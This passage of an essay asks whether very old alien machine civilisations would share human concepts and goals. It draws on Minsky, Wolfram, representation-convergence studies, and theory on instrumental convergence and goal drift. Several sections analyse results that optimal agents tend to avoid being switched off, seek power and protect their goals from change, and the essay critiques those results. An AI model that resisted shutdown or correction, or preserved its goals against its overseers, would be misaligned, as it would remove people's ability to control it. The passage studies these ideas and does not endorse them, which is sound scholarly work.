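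His economics principle starts from the fact that every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials. To use them well, he argued, an intelligence must develop symbols for objects, causes and goals, and must remember the procedures that worked. Suppose an animal sees scenes that may contain any of 50 features, which can combine in about a quadrillion ways. It would almost never see the same scene twice, and nothing it learned from one would help it with the next. If it groups some of the features into a thing, such as a snake, it can recognise the snake in a new place and do what worked before. An imaginary critic in the essay suggests that aliens might perceive whole scenes at once, without our clumsy division into things. Minsky replies that this would take more resources, because a mind that takes one part at a time can apply all its machinery to each part.

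Causes and goals are useful for similar reasons. An animal that learns what makes things happen can choose actions that change what happens, and one that has a goal can tell whether it is making progress. Minsky had in mind the General Problem Solver, a theory from the late 1950s by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, in which a system reaches a goal by replacing hard problems with easier ones. He admitted that he couldn't prove every intelligence must work this way, but said he knew of no other idea as powerful.

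The sparseness principle explains why different minds would arrive at the same ideas. Minsky held that a few ideas, such as arithmetic, are far simpler than anything else that could do the same job. A mind that develops by trying simple possibilities first will find them long before it finds the alternatives.

He supported this with an experiment on Turing machines, the idealised computers that Alan Turing described in 1936. A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares and a head that reads one square at a time. A table of rules determines what the head writes, which way it moves and which internal state the machine enters next. With help from his student Daniel Bobrow, Minsky listed the possible machines one by one and looked at what the first few thousand did. Some stopped, many erased whatever was on the tape, and most repeated the same steps forever. The few that did anything interesting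 all made a string of symbols one symbol longer, again and again. Minsky regarded this as counting. He reasoned that machines that count in some other way must exist, but that they would be so much more complicated that a growing mind would come across ordinary counting many times first.

As a schoolboy, Minsky tried to invent a rival arithmetic with three signs instead of plus and minus, and failed. Removing a number does not work either. If 4 did not exist and 2 plus 2 made 5, then 5 would have to be even, as would 7 and 9, and after all the necessary changes the old numbers would merely have new names. If two numbers were made equal, such as 139 and 145, then 6 would equal 0 and 4 plus 5 would equal 3, so the numbers would be no use for counting sheep. Minsky concluded that anything resembling arithmetic is either arithmetic itself or unthinkably complicated, and that this is why people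 can communicate perfectly about numbers.

This is persuasive for arithmetic, but the machines are weaker evidence than they look. A single rule, "if the square is blank, write a 1 and move right", lengthens a string forever, so a machine that can do little except write on a tape was likely to do that first. The sample was also tiny. In one standard notation with two symbols, there are 64 machines with one internal state, 20,736 with two and nearly 17 million with three. Adding marks to a tape is also far from multiplication, and even further from the concept of a goal. Minsky suspected that ideas about objects, causes and goals were isolated in the same way, but he worked out only the example of arithmetic.

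### What remains after a billion years

Minsky's critic also asks about aliens who have evolved so far beyond us that we cannot understand their concerns. Minsky concedes that communication with them "may be infeasible", and that his arguments may hold only for relatively early stages of mental evolution, when beings still care about survival, communication and control over the physical world. Beyond that, we may be unable to sympathise with what they come to value. He still hopes to communicate with whatever remains of the mechanisms they use to keep track of space and time.

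This limits the argument considerably, since the oldest civilisations would be long past the early stages. But age doesn't weaken both principles equally. The sparseness principle concerns what a mind finds first. It suggests that an old civilisation discovered counting at some point, and there is no obvious reason for it to have forgotten, just as mathematicians who work on complex numbers can still count. We can infer very little from the principle about the ideas the civilisation found over the next billion years, when it could have searched far beyond the simplest ones. Minsky himself thought that sparseness must fail at some point, because complicated things allow so many variations.

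The economics principle should hold for longer, because even a civilisation that spans a galaxy has finite energy and has to wait for its signals to arrive. It would need some way to decide how to allocate its resources. Humans who could read its records might see how much energy went to each project, much as an auditor who knows no chemistry can see what a drug company spends on each laboratory, but they might still have no idea what the projects were for.

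### Would aliens have our science?

Carl Sagan expected science to provide a common language. "Science is the Greek of the interstellar Rosetta Stone," he wrote in 1975 (quoted in Simons, *A Philosophy of First Contact*, 2021). The Rosetta Stone carries the same text in Greek and in Egyptian scripts, which helped scholars decipher hieroglyphs. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher disagreed in *Extraterrestrial Science*, which appeared in the same 1985 book as Minsky's essay. He described science as an interaction between nature and those who inquire into it. All inquirers face the same nature, but what they learn also depends on their senses, their needs and what interests them. Rescher thought we should presume that the science of remote aliens is inaccessible to us, like human science of the remote future. A very old civilisation's science would be both alien and far ahead of ours. He also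 denied that intelligent beings inevitably develop science.

Futurism describes an imaginary species, the Krikkits, who cannot see and have limited echolocation. They build an advanced technological civilisation, but don't learn that they have a moon or that stars exist until they have industrialised, discovered electricity and magnetism, and developed radar and radio. The example supports Rescher's view about the order in which a species makes discoveries more than his view about what it ultimately discovers, because the Krikkits eventually find the same stars that we see.

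Human astronomers rely on instruments to detect radio waves and gravitational waves, which nobody can sense directly. Differences in senses should therefore matter less for a civilisation that can build whatever detectors it likes. But differences in interests needn't shrink as a civilisation ages, because it still has to choose where to point its detectors.

Whiteson (2026), in *Do aliens do physics?*, suggests that technology could develop without theoretical understanding, and that aliens might understand even time and causality differently, although Minsky thought every intelligence would need the concept of causality. Whiteson and Warner, in *What If Aliens Don’t Actually Do Science?*, ask how we know that technologically advanced aliens want to understand the universe at all. Minsky roughly estimated that evolution needed a trillion bird-years to discover flight, while people needed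 only hundreds of person-years. So working devices can appear without anyone understanding them, but very slowly. A civilisation billions of years old has had plenty of time for this, but one that built thinking machines within a few centuries of inventing radio, as Schneider and Shostak expect, has not.

Even if aliens had our mathematics and physics, it's unclear how much that would help us converse with them. Minsky was hopeful about LINCOS, a language by the mathematician Hans Freudenthal that starts from elementary mathematics and builds up to social ideas. Simons is doubtful, seeing "quite a gap between prime numbers and daily conversations". He draws on the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem, who mocked "the myth of our cognitive universality". In Lem's novel *Solaris*, scientists study an ocean that covers a planet and appears to be alive. It never responds to the same stimulus in the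 same way twice, and their large and chaotic field of research fails to produce a single indisputable conclusion. Simons argues that in such an encounter we would often lack the right questions as well as the right answers. Lem invented the ocean to be incomprehensible, so the novel isn't evidence of how likely such a failure is. But Minsky's argument does allow for a mind like the ocean's, far beyond the simple ideas that everyone finds first.

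### Computation without purposes

Stephen Wolfram (2022), in *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology*, also bases his view of alien minds on experiments with simple programs, but he reaches a very different conclusion. One of his programs, rule 30, sets the next colour of each cell in a row of black and white cells from its present colour and those of its two neighbours. The result is irregular enough to be a good source of random-looking numbers, and people still don't understand some fairly basic things about it. Wolfram draws his Principle of Computational Equivalence from many such cases. It is the claim that almost any process whose behaviour is not obviously simple performs computations as sophisticated as any other. He supports this with experiments but has no general proof. If it is right, the swirling patterns on a planet like Jupiter are, purely as computation, as sophisticated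 as what goes on in a human brain.

Wolfram concludes that alien intelligence is all around us, including in the weather, but he sees no obvious way to attribute purposes or intentions to the weather's computations. Minsky had earlier considered whether storms and streams might be intelligent in some other way. He replied that it makes no sense to use the same word if nobody can say how their intelligence resembles ours. On Dennett's view, too, a storm would have desires only if attributing them to it improved the forecast.

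This is partly a dispute about the word "intelligence", but if elaborate computation is common in nature, as Wolfram's principle implies, then complexity is poor evidence of purpose. For example, an astronomer who found an intricate pattern in the gas around a star could not conclude from its intricacy that somebody had made it.

Even if Wolfram's argument is right, a machine civilisation could still have purposes, because its first machines, unlike a storm, came from builders who wanted them to do something. Those purposes might not last, however. Wolfram points out that it would be hard to explain to someone from a few hundred years ago why people walk on treadmills or trade cryptocurrency.

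Wolfram also pictures all possible computations laid out in a space, where minds with similar rules are near each other and "robust concepts" can carry over from one to another. The human idea of excitement might carry over to dogs, but it's unclear what it would mean for the weather. This picture is attractive and close to Sloman's, but Wolfram gives no way of working out how near a machine civilisation would be to us.

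### Machines modelled on brains

Schneider makes more definite predictions, but about a narrower group. In *Alien minds* she singles out biologically inspired superintelligences, machines whose design takes after the brains of living creatures. Conscious Entities lists five things she tentatively expects of them:

- The brain of the species that created the machine offers insight into how the machine thinks.
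- The machine may have representations that don't depend on viewpoint, so that it can recognise a thing from any angle.
- It has language-like thoughts, which it can build from reusable parts and place inside one another.
- It may have one or more global workspaces. A global workspace makes a small part of what a mind is processing available to the rest of it.
- People can understand its processing by dividing it into parts with different functions.

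According to the blog, a machine could hardly be very bright without the abilities described in the second and third predictions. A mind that had to relearn how to recognise a spacecraft whenever the craft turned round would waste a lot of effort. Minsky argued that beings who cannot treat one thought as a component of another will not have general intelligence, whatever their other skills. This makes the predictions less interesting, but it makes the abilities more likely to survive repeated redesign. Later versions of the machine might still implement them very differently.

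The first prediction depends on ancestry, and each redesign could remove some of what the machine inherited. A modern car still has wheels, but its designers no longer think much about horse-drawn carriages. A single workspace might not survive expansion, either. In a mind the size of a galaxy, signals would take too long to bring everything together in one place before each decision. It might have many local workspaces, although the blog raises the question of whether having more than one would defeat the purpose. The prediction about separate parts is hard to judge. Engineers like separate parts because they can repair one without disturbing the rest. A machine that redesigns itself would benefit in the same way, unless it found that more interconnected designs worked better.

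Schneider accepts this kind of limit. In Nautilus she writes that the first superintelligent machines might have a structure we could roughly understand, and might even keep biological goals such as survival and reproduction. But self-improvement could quickly make them unrecognisable, unless they put a "design ceiling" on their own minds. Her predictions, like Minsky's argument, are therefore weakest for the civilisations that have changed most, and most useful for young machines and old ones that stopped changing.

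### Tests on artificial networks

Engineers have built capable AI systems without programming in symbols for objects or causes, so researchers can check whether separately built systems end up with similar concepts anyway. A neural network turns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a long list of numbers called a representation. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that increasingly capable networks converge on a shared statistical representation of the world, even if they have different designs or one handles images and another text (*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, 2026).

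Two networks may produce lists of different lengths, so researchers compare how each network relates the inputs to one another rather than comparing the lists number by number. Suppose they have a thousand photographs with captions. For a photograph of a beagle, they find the ten other photographs that the image network places nearest to it, and for its caption, the ten other captions that the language network places nearest. If four of the ten match, the overlap is 0.4. This is a local measure. Global measures, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), compare the whole pattern of similarities.

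Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that network size, and the way researchers combine scores from a network's many layers, can inflate these measures. They corrected for this by using random shuffling to estimate how high the scores would be if nothing really corresponded. After the correction, the trend towards greater similarity in larger models largely disappeared for the global measures but remained for the local ones. Larger networks were more alike in which items they placed near each other, but not much more alike in the distances between items.

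Global convergence is still an open question. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the trend towards it can vanish because of how the correction treats the best score over many layers. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence that representations converge "already overwhelming", but finds no consensus on what they converge to.

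Neural networks may be converging on something that their designers gave them. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) studied language models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The models were similar mainly in the layers that process the input, not in the reasoning that followed, and they were most similar on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. On CKA, a measure of similarity, untrained models with random parameters scored 0.864 and trained models scored 0.612, so training had made them less alike. The paper attributes the remaining similarity to shared architecture and data. CKA is one of the measures that Gröger and colleagues found unreliable without correction, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but they make it hard to take a high score as a sign that two networks have discovered the same things about the world.

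Part of the problem is that the hypothesis is vague. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can assess it without specifying what they are comparing and what counts as the same. If the standard is loose enough, agreement on a limited sample is nearly trivial, but if it requires identical distances, networks of different designs generally can't meet it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that matching statistics may be spurious correlations, and that a stronger version of the hypothesis may need to look at what representations do in a task. Looking at what they do would also test Minsky's argument better, because he thought minds form concepts to help them act. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) begins to do this by studying networks that predict the effects of actions, an area it describes as largely unexplored.

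Another result, about how a mind is organised, bears on Schneider's prediction about workspaces. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues (2026) studied Claude, a language model made by their employer, Anthropic. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures the average causal effect of the model's internal activity on its later output across many contexts, and so picks out the concepts the model is "poised to verbalize" (Bownds 2026, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*). Dehaene and Naccache, whose theory of the brain inspired the work, describe these concepts as occupying a band of the model's intermediate layers (*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, 2026). Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares them to the small part of human brain activity that people can describe,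 control and reason with. Hugging Face's *J-Space* notes that the finding doesn't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

If a workspace emerges from training, many kinds of mind might develop one. But Claude learned from text by people, who write about what their own workspaces make available to them, and the lens is designed specifically to find things the model might put into words. A machine that had never encountered human language might be organised quite differently.

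All these tests have a similar weakness, because their data reflect human choices. Photographs show what people chose to photograph, mostly from about head height and in visible light, and captions sort the contents into human categories. When two networks both place beagles near terriers, the match may reflect something about dogs or how people classify them. A better experiment would train one network on sonar echoes from a stretch of seabed and another, with a very different design, on chemical traces from the same place, both without human labels. If both came to represent the same rocks and fish, that would be much stronger evidence for Minsky's view, though it would still come from one planet and from networks that humans designed.

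### Do shared concepts bring shared goals?

Minds can share concepts and still have different goals. Two chess players have the same concepts of check, sacrifice and stalemate, but each wants the other to lose. If Minsky is right that every intelligence needs the concept of a goal, then an old machine civilisation can think about what it wants, but this doesn't tell us what it wants. Creatures can also share a goal without sharing many concepts. A bat and a swallow both want to catch insects, although the bat finds them by echo and the swallow by sight.

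Shared concepts would make it easier to understand an old civilisation's goals. If it divided the world into objects and causes, as we do, we could probably describe some of its goals. We might also be able to predict some of its instrumental goals, because a mind that can plan and keep track of its energy usually has a reason to want more, whatever its final goals are. But those final goals could change completely while its concepts stayed the same. For example, people have used the same arithmetic to count enemies killed in battle and children vaccinated against measles.

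## What intelligence and great age would do to goals

The minds of an old machine civilisation would be very intelligent as well as very old, and either property might make some final goals more likely than others. Nobody can observe a mind for a million years, so the evidence comes from decision theory, which studies how an ideally rational agent would choose, and from the theory of evolution.

### Can an intelligent mind want anything?

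The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named in his 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will*, holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. On this view, intelligence is skill at finding the means to an end, whatever the end is. A navigator can use the same skill to sail to Lisbon or to Lagos, and improving it won't make her prefer either. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow gives the examples of a brilliant AI that wants only to dance the Macarena and one that wants only to reshape the Earth into a tetrahedron.

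The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and it doesn't imply that all goals are equally likely. Gallow grants that a machine trained for a task may well be more likely to have that task as a goal than any other single goal. Since builders made the first machines for some purpose, anyone who argues from orthogonality that an old civilisation's goals would be bizarre must also assume that those goals were picked more or less at random or changed later.

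### Means that suit many ends

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same instrumental goals. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued for it in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom developed it in 2012. Suppose a machine wants to calculate as many digits of π as possible. It will calculate more if it keeps running, if nobody changes what it wants, if it becomes better at arithmetic, and if it has more computers and energy. The same is true of a machine that wants paperclips. If Omohundro and Bostrom are right, we could predict much of a civilisation's behaviour without knowing its final goals.

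Bostrom reasons that because these things are useful for most goals, many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to that inference. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which seek power but don't usually obliterate all their competitors. An old civilisation might likewise leave the matter in a neighbouring galaxy alone, even if it had a use for it, because fetching it would take too long or because others live there.

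### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to formalise instrumental convergence mathematically. They model an agent's world as a Markov decision process, with a finite list of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for being in each state. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. A policy specifies what the agent does in every state, and an optimal policy maximises the total discounted reward.

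In the paper's main example, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or switch itself off for ever. It can settle permanently in one spot in the left room or either of two in the right, so there are four possible final states, including being switched off. If the agent is patient enough to care only about where it ends up, and the rewards are random, being switched off will be the best of the four at most a quarter of the time.

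The theorems hold for any set of rewards, not only random ones. Turner and colleagues consider every way of reassigning the rewards among the states. Suppose one choice leads to a region that contains a copy of everything available in another region, and perhaps more. They prove that, under certain conditions on how the regions connect, at least as many reassignments favour the region with more options as favour the other. They then show that at least half of all reassignments make it best for a patient agent to avoid being switched off. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises the figure to at least three-quarters in a small example. It also suggests that in the video game Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best to die immediately.

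They define the power of a state *s* as the agent's average ability to collect rewards from then on:

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

V*(*s*) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, and E averages over the rewards the states might have. Subtracting R(*s*) removes the current reward, which the agent can't change. The factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as the agent becomes more patient. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the switched-off state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A spot in the right room has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

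These results cover only optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe, and real agents rarely act optimally or see everything. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the theory to policies that real systems learn. Turner and colleagues also conjecture, but haven't proved, that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

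Thorstad shows that the theorems depend heavily on how one divides the world into states. He replaces the switched-off state with Dreamland, a large network of connected states that the agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reassignments favour going there. If a sophisticated agent would disregard the number of states in Dreamland because they are all much alike, then counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour.

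The same problem affects predictions about old civilisations. If someone divides staying at home into a billion kinds of daydream, and colonising the galaxy into a million kinds of outpost, they could use the theorem to predict that most civilisations stay at home. Dividing the same options differently could lead to the opposite prediction.

### Minds with random desires

Gallow considers a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. He uses a random number to represent how much Sia wants each complete way the world could go. The numbers are independent and come from distributions that are symmetric around the same average. Under these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two actions, even if one saves her life and the other ends it.

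Sia does show some biases when she has more options or must make several choices in a row. She is somewhat more likely to choose actions with predictable results. In one illustration with three actions, she has a 38% chance of choosing the most predictable and a 29% chance of choosing the least predictable. She also tends to put off irreversible choices. Suppose she sees a different prize every day for a hundred days, and can either take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait. She will take the first prize only if it is her favourite of the hundred. If each prize is equally likely to be her favourite, she has a 99% chance of waiting on the first day.

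For the same reason, Sia tends to keep her desires. Suppose she can choose between prizes *a* and *b* with her present desires, or first adopt new desires that will certainly make her choose *a*. She could end up with *a* and her old desires, *b* and her old desires, or *a* and her new desires. Changing her desires is best only if she likes the last outcome most. If all three outcomes are equally likely to be her favourite, she will keep her desires two times in three. With ten prizes, she will keep them ten times in eleven.

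Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence. Even a bias towards having more choices need not favour staying alive. If the safe option ends the game and Russian roulette gives survivors another round, Sia will usually play Russian roulette.

This is a strong result about agents with random desires, but those desires are very strange. How much Sia likes one possible future is independent of how much she likes any other, so a Sia who loves a future with a million paperclips might hate one with a million and one. A machine that wants *more* of something has a reason to gather resources, and most random Sias lack that reason. An old civilisation whose founders built machines to produce energy, knowledge or comfort would probably have desires of this simpler kind, at least at first.

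In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the idea that Gallow and Thorstad criticise. In his framework, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over final outcomes. He proves that, on one strict definition of "wider", any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will choose the option with more power. But most real choices open up some possibilities and close off others, so there may be no fact about which option gives more power.

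A case adapted from his proof shows why. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving each of the others with a probability of 1/9. Another lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/4, leaving each of the others at 1/12. An agent that only wants to avoid one particular outcome will choose the first option, while an agent that only wants to bring one about will choose the second. Nobody can predict the choice without knowing something about what the agent wants.

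Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence is most useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. It is much less useful in a world with many powerful rivals. A civilisation alone in its galaxy might have such a chance, so we could perhaps predict that it would expand early on. But once it controlled everything it could reach, it would have little more power to gain, and what it did next would depend mainly on its final goals.

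### Would better reasoning lead to the same morality?

Some philosophers think that reason can discover what is worth wanting, and that very intelligent minds would therefore come to agree. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend such a view in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014). They follow the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who held that anyone who thinks clearly can see that one individual's good matters no more than another's. Evolution easily explains why people favour their own children, but less easily why anyone would believe that a stranger's child matters just as much, since people who acted on that belief would leave fewer descendants. De Lazari-Radek and Singer conclude that we reach this belief by reasoning, a general ability that also lets us do advanced mathematics.

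If they are right, ancient minds on opposite sides of the universe might share a basic moral belief that some humans already hold. That belief would still leave open much of what those minds wanted. Two people can be equally committed to impartial kindness while one spends her evenings playing the violin and the other spends hers studying beetles.

The usual objection, which goes back to David Hume, is that knowing a truth need not motivate anyone to act on it. A man may accept that a stranger's pain matters as much as his own and still buy a boat with money that could have paid for the stranger's operation. He might feel guilty, because he also wants to be a decent person. A machine without that desire could know that pain matters and have no motive to prevent it. Bostrom made the related point in 2012 that the orthogonality thesis could be true even if there are objective moral facts.

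A defender of moral convergence could answer that anyone who really understands that they ought to do something is at least slightly inclined to do it, so a machine with no such inclination would not have understood. But the defender would then need a reason to think that intelligent machines must reach this kind of understanding. A machine could lack it and still predict exactly what moral people would do and win every argument about ethics.

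In an essay for Centauri Dreams, the futurist John Smart argues that networks of minds become more ethical and empathic as they grow more complex. As historical evidence, he cites books by Steven Pinker and Rutger Bregman, who argue that human societies have increasingly constrained people to behave well. He expects postbiological minds to go further, but admits that "there is little science today to prove or disprove such beliefs." Even if the human trend is real, it took place among social mammals who needed one another's cooperation, which a machine that runs a planetary system by itself may not need.

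Thorstad offers some evidence from a test in which he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to consider giving every living person tumours to speed up the research. This shows that a machine can learn moral reasons along with the rest of human knowledge and cite them against a badly stated goal. But GPT-4o learned from human writing, and its makers trained it to give acceptable answers, so the test doesn't show where reasoning alone would lead a mind with a different history.

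### How long could a goal last?

Even if intelligence does not constrain a civilisation's final goals, great age might. Its goals could stay the same because it protects them, or they could change through random drift, deliberate revision, or some members making more copies of themselves than others.

Suppose a final goal has a one-in-a-million chance of changing each year. The probability that it survives *t* years is (1 − 0.000001)^*t*, or about e^(−*t*/1,000,000). The goal then has about a 37% chance of surviving a million years. Its chance of surviving a billion years is e^(−1000), a decimal with more than 400 zeros before the first nonzero digit. To have a 90% chance of lasting a billion years, the goal would need an annual risk of change of about one in ten billion.

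No human institution comes close to that, but machines have methods that humans lack. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could keep pursuing a detailed set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. It could store the values digitally, correct errors as they arose, and keep copies of early minds to consult if anyone disagreed about what the values meant.

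Error correction can greatly reduce the risk that a goal changes by accident. Suppose a civilisation keeps three copies of its goal, each with a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong in a year, and compares them annually. If one copy differs, it is corrected to match the other two. This fails only if two copies go wrong in the same year, a chance of about three in a trillion. Over a billion years, the total risk is about 0.3%.

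Correcting errors is harder over great distances. If the copies are 1,000 light years apart and compare themselves every 2,000 years, each has a 0.2% chance of going wrong between comparisons. With three copies, the vote would fail about six times on average over a billion years. Using five copies would cut the chance of any failure in that time to about 4%. Random errors alone therefore needn't change the goals of a civilisation that corrects them.

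Copies can't protect a goal from a flaw they all share, or from an argument that persuades them all. The goal's meaning could also change while its wording stayed the same. For example, a civilisation might keep the instruction "protect every person" while its idea of what counts as a person slowly changed.

Small random changes to a goal add up if nothing corrects them. If a goal moved one step in a random direction every century, it would typically be about 100 steps from where it started after a million years and about 3,200 after a billion, because the typical distance grows with the square root of the number of steps. Two civilisations that began with the same goal would drift away from each other as well as from their founders.

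### Would a mind want to keep its goals?

A machine that wants paperclips can expect fewer of them if it stops wanting them, so it seems to have a reason to protect its goal. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that rationality does not require it to do so. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has that goal, so at no point does it fail to pursue a goal it has. A reader commenting on a forum post of the same name about the paper replied that an AI may judge its entire future by the values it holds today. Such an AI would try to keep those values.

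Both sides may be right about different goals. A father who wants his daughter to be happy in twenty years would refuse a pill that ended his love for her, because he would then do less to help her. A smoker who craves a cigarette might gladly take a pill that ended the craving. Whether an old civilisation protects its goals therefore depends partly on whether those goals concern the distant future.

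A machine civilisation might also *want* to revise its goals. People often hope to become wiser and to care about better things, and a civilisation could share that hope. Suppose it revises its goals every 10,000 years and keeps 99.99% of what it cared about each time. After a billion years and 100,000 revisions, it would have kept less than 0.005% of what its founders cared about. The founders might be appalled by the result, even if each version of the civilisation had approved of the next.

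Revision differs from drift because the civilisation has a reason for each change. If de Lazari-Radek and Singer are right that reasoning leads towards impartial benevolence, and if civilisations act on their conclusions, revision could make their goals more alike even if their founders were very different. If they are wrong, a civilisation's later goals may depend on the goals it started with and which arguments it happened to hear first.

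### Selection among copies

Natural selection operates wherever things make copies of themselves, the copies inherit traits, and some of those traits lead to more copies. Programs can meet these conditions, as animals do. Suppose one copy in a million has a trait that lets it make 0.1% more copies per generation than the others. Copies with the trait will outnumber the rest after about 14,000 generations. If each generation lasts a thousand years, that takes 14 million years, which is a short time for a civilisation a billion years old.

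In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom worried that competition of this kind would eliminate much of what makes life worth living. Minds that spent some of their time on play, art or friendship might lose out to minds that only worked. He thought preventing this might take a singleton, a single authority powerful enough to control the competition.

Selection acts directly on what minds do, and only indirectly on what they want. Suppose one machine wants to make paperclips, another wants to compose symphonies, and both are very patient. Each will first gather energy and copy itself as fast as it can, leaving the paperclips or symphonies until later, so the two could look the same from the outside for millions of years. The symphony lover will fall behind only if it insists on composing now. Competition would therefore favour patience and a readiness to make copies, but it might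 preserve many different final goals.

### Ćirković's city-states

In *Against the Empire*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković (2008) argues that civilisations lose their motives for expansion once they are no longer biological. He contrasts an "empire-state", which keeps spreading to new stars, with a "city-state", which stays in or near its home planetary system and concentrates on using its resources more efficiently.

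Ćirković accuses many futurists of inconsistency and thinks they have imagined only "new means toward old ends." They explain the human urge to expand by natural selection, because creatures that filled new habitats and had many offspring left more descendants. But they also expect our successors to be machines, which have no genes to pass on and no infants to protect. Ćirković argues that if biology was the reason for expansion, that reason would not apply to machines.

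Ćirković adds that a city-state could manage without new stars for an extremely long time. Fusion converts less than 1% of a star's mass into usable energy, and the gravitational field of the remnant it leaves, such as a white dwarf or a black hole, holds at least ten times as much. Expansion also delays communication, which makes a civilisation less efficient. Ćirković, who borrows Dick's Intelligence Principle, still expects city-states to watch the galaxy closely.

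Ćirković's argument is a good answer to the view that life naturally expands. But a motive can outlast its original cause, as when people who use contraception still enjoy sex. If the first machines inherited an urge to expand from their builders, goal preservation could maintain it for a billion years. A civilisation could also expand without any such urge. The machine that calculates π will calculate more digits with a second star, however efficiently it uses the energy of its first.

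Selection may also continue without biology. Ćirković quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who describes technological optimists' argument from economic trends and evolutionary processes that our descendants could colonise other stars and galaxies. Ćirković asks why they would, and suspects that civilisations that do so are a vanishingly small share of the possibilities. But even a few may come to occupy most of the inhabited planetary systems. Suppose 999 city-states each stay in one system, while another civilisation starts with one and doubles its number every 100,000 years. After a million years it will have 1,024 systems, more than all the others combined.

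Ćirković mentions a proposal that efficient city-states might contain any neighbour that tried to build an empire. That could work, but they would have to project power far beyond their own planetary systems, so they might have to behave a little like empires themselves.

Selection could also favour keeping quiet. In *Too Damned Quiet?*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2011) suggests that civilisations that advertise themselves across interstellar distances may attract predators. The survivors would be the ones that nobody had noticed, whether they hid on purpose or lacked the initiative to go anywhere. Kent doubts that advanced aliens would have outgrown competition. He accepts that almost everything about their psychology may be unrecognisable to us, but his best guess is that any species with significant resources has kept "a powerful urge to live and to multiply."

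Neither Kent nor Hanson has observations of such competition. They disagree with Ćirković partly about whether civilisations ever meet. If civilisations are too far apart to reach one another, an empire can't threaten a city-state and selection between civilisations can't begin, though selection could still occur among the copies within a civilisation.

### Whom would old minds resemble?

Of these processes, only goal preservation would reliably make old minds resemble their founders, and it would make them resemble one another only if their founders were already alike. Random drift would not make them resemble their founders or one another. Selection would make them behave alike, at least where they face similar competition, but it would do much less to make their ultimate goals alike. Deliberate revision would bring them together only if reasoning leads different minds to the same values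 and moves them to act on those values.

Which process dominates probably depends on how many independent powers there are. If a single authority controls a civilisation without rivals, it can correct errors and stop any of its copies from multiplying too fast, so its goals will change mainly when it decides to change them. Among many independent powers, one that puts too much effort into its founders' wishes may lose out to one that puts the same effort into growth or defence. A civilisation spread over thousands of light years might gradually move from the first situation to the second, because its centre would learn of a rebellion only thousands of years after it began.

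Another reason to expect very old civilisations to be good at preserving their goals is that civilisations whose goals change often are more likely to adopt one that destroys them. Suppose half of all civilisations have a one-in-a-million chance of changing their goals each year, the other half have a one-in-ten-billion chance, and one change in a hundred produces a goal that destroys the civilisation. After a billion years, only about one in 22,000 of the changeable civilisations would still exist, compared with 99.9% of the stable ones. Nearly all billion-year-old civilisations would then be ones that rarely changed their goals.

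These figures are invented, and never changing goals could also be fatal. A civilisation that could never stop wanting to live on its home planet would die with the planet. One that revised its goals often, but checked each new goal for danger, might last as long as one that never revised them. But if stable goals help civilisations survive, the oldest machines might still want some of what their biological founders wanted, such as safety for their kin or the respect of their peers. We would have a better chance of understanding those goals than goals that had drifted at random for a billion years.

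## Would a very old civilisation be curious about us?

An old civilisation might have kept its founders' curiosity. Even if it hadn't, it might still watch us because the information was useful. Anyone who predicts that it would ignore us therefore has to claim both that it has no curiosity we could satisfy and that nothing it learned about us would help with its other goals. We can't check either claim on an actual machine civilisation, but psychologists have described how curiosity works in people, and decision theorists have worked out when information is worth having.

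### Curiosity in people

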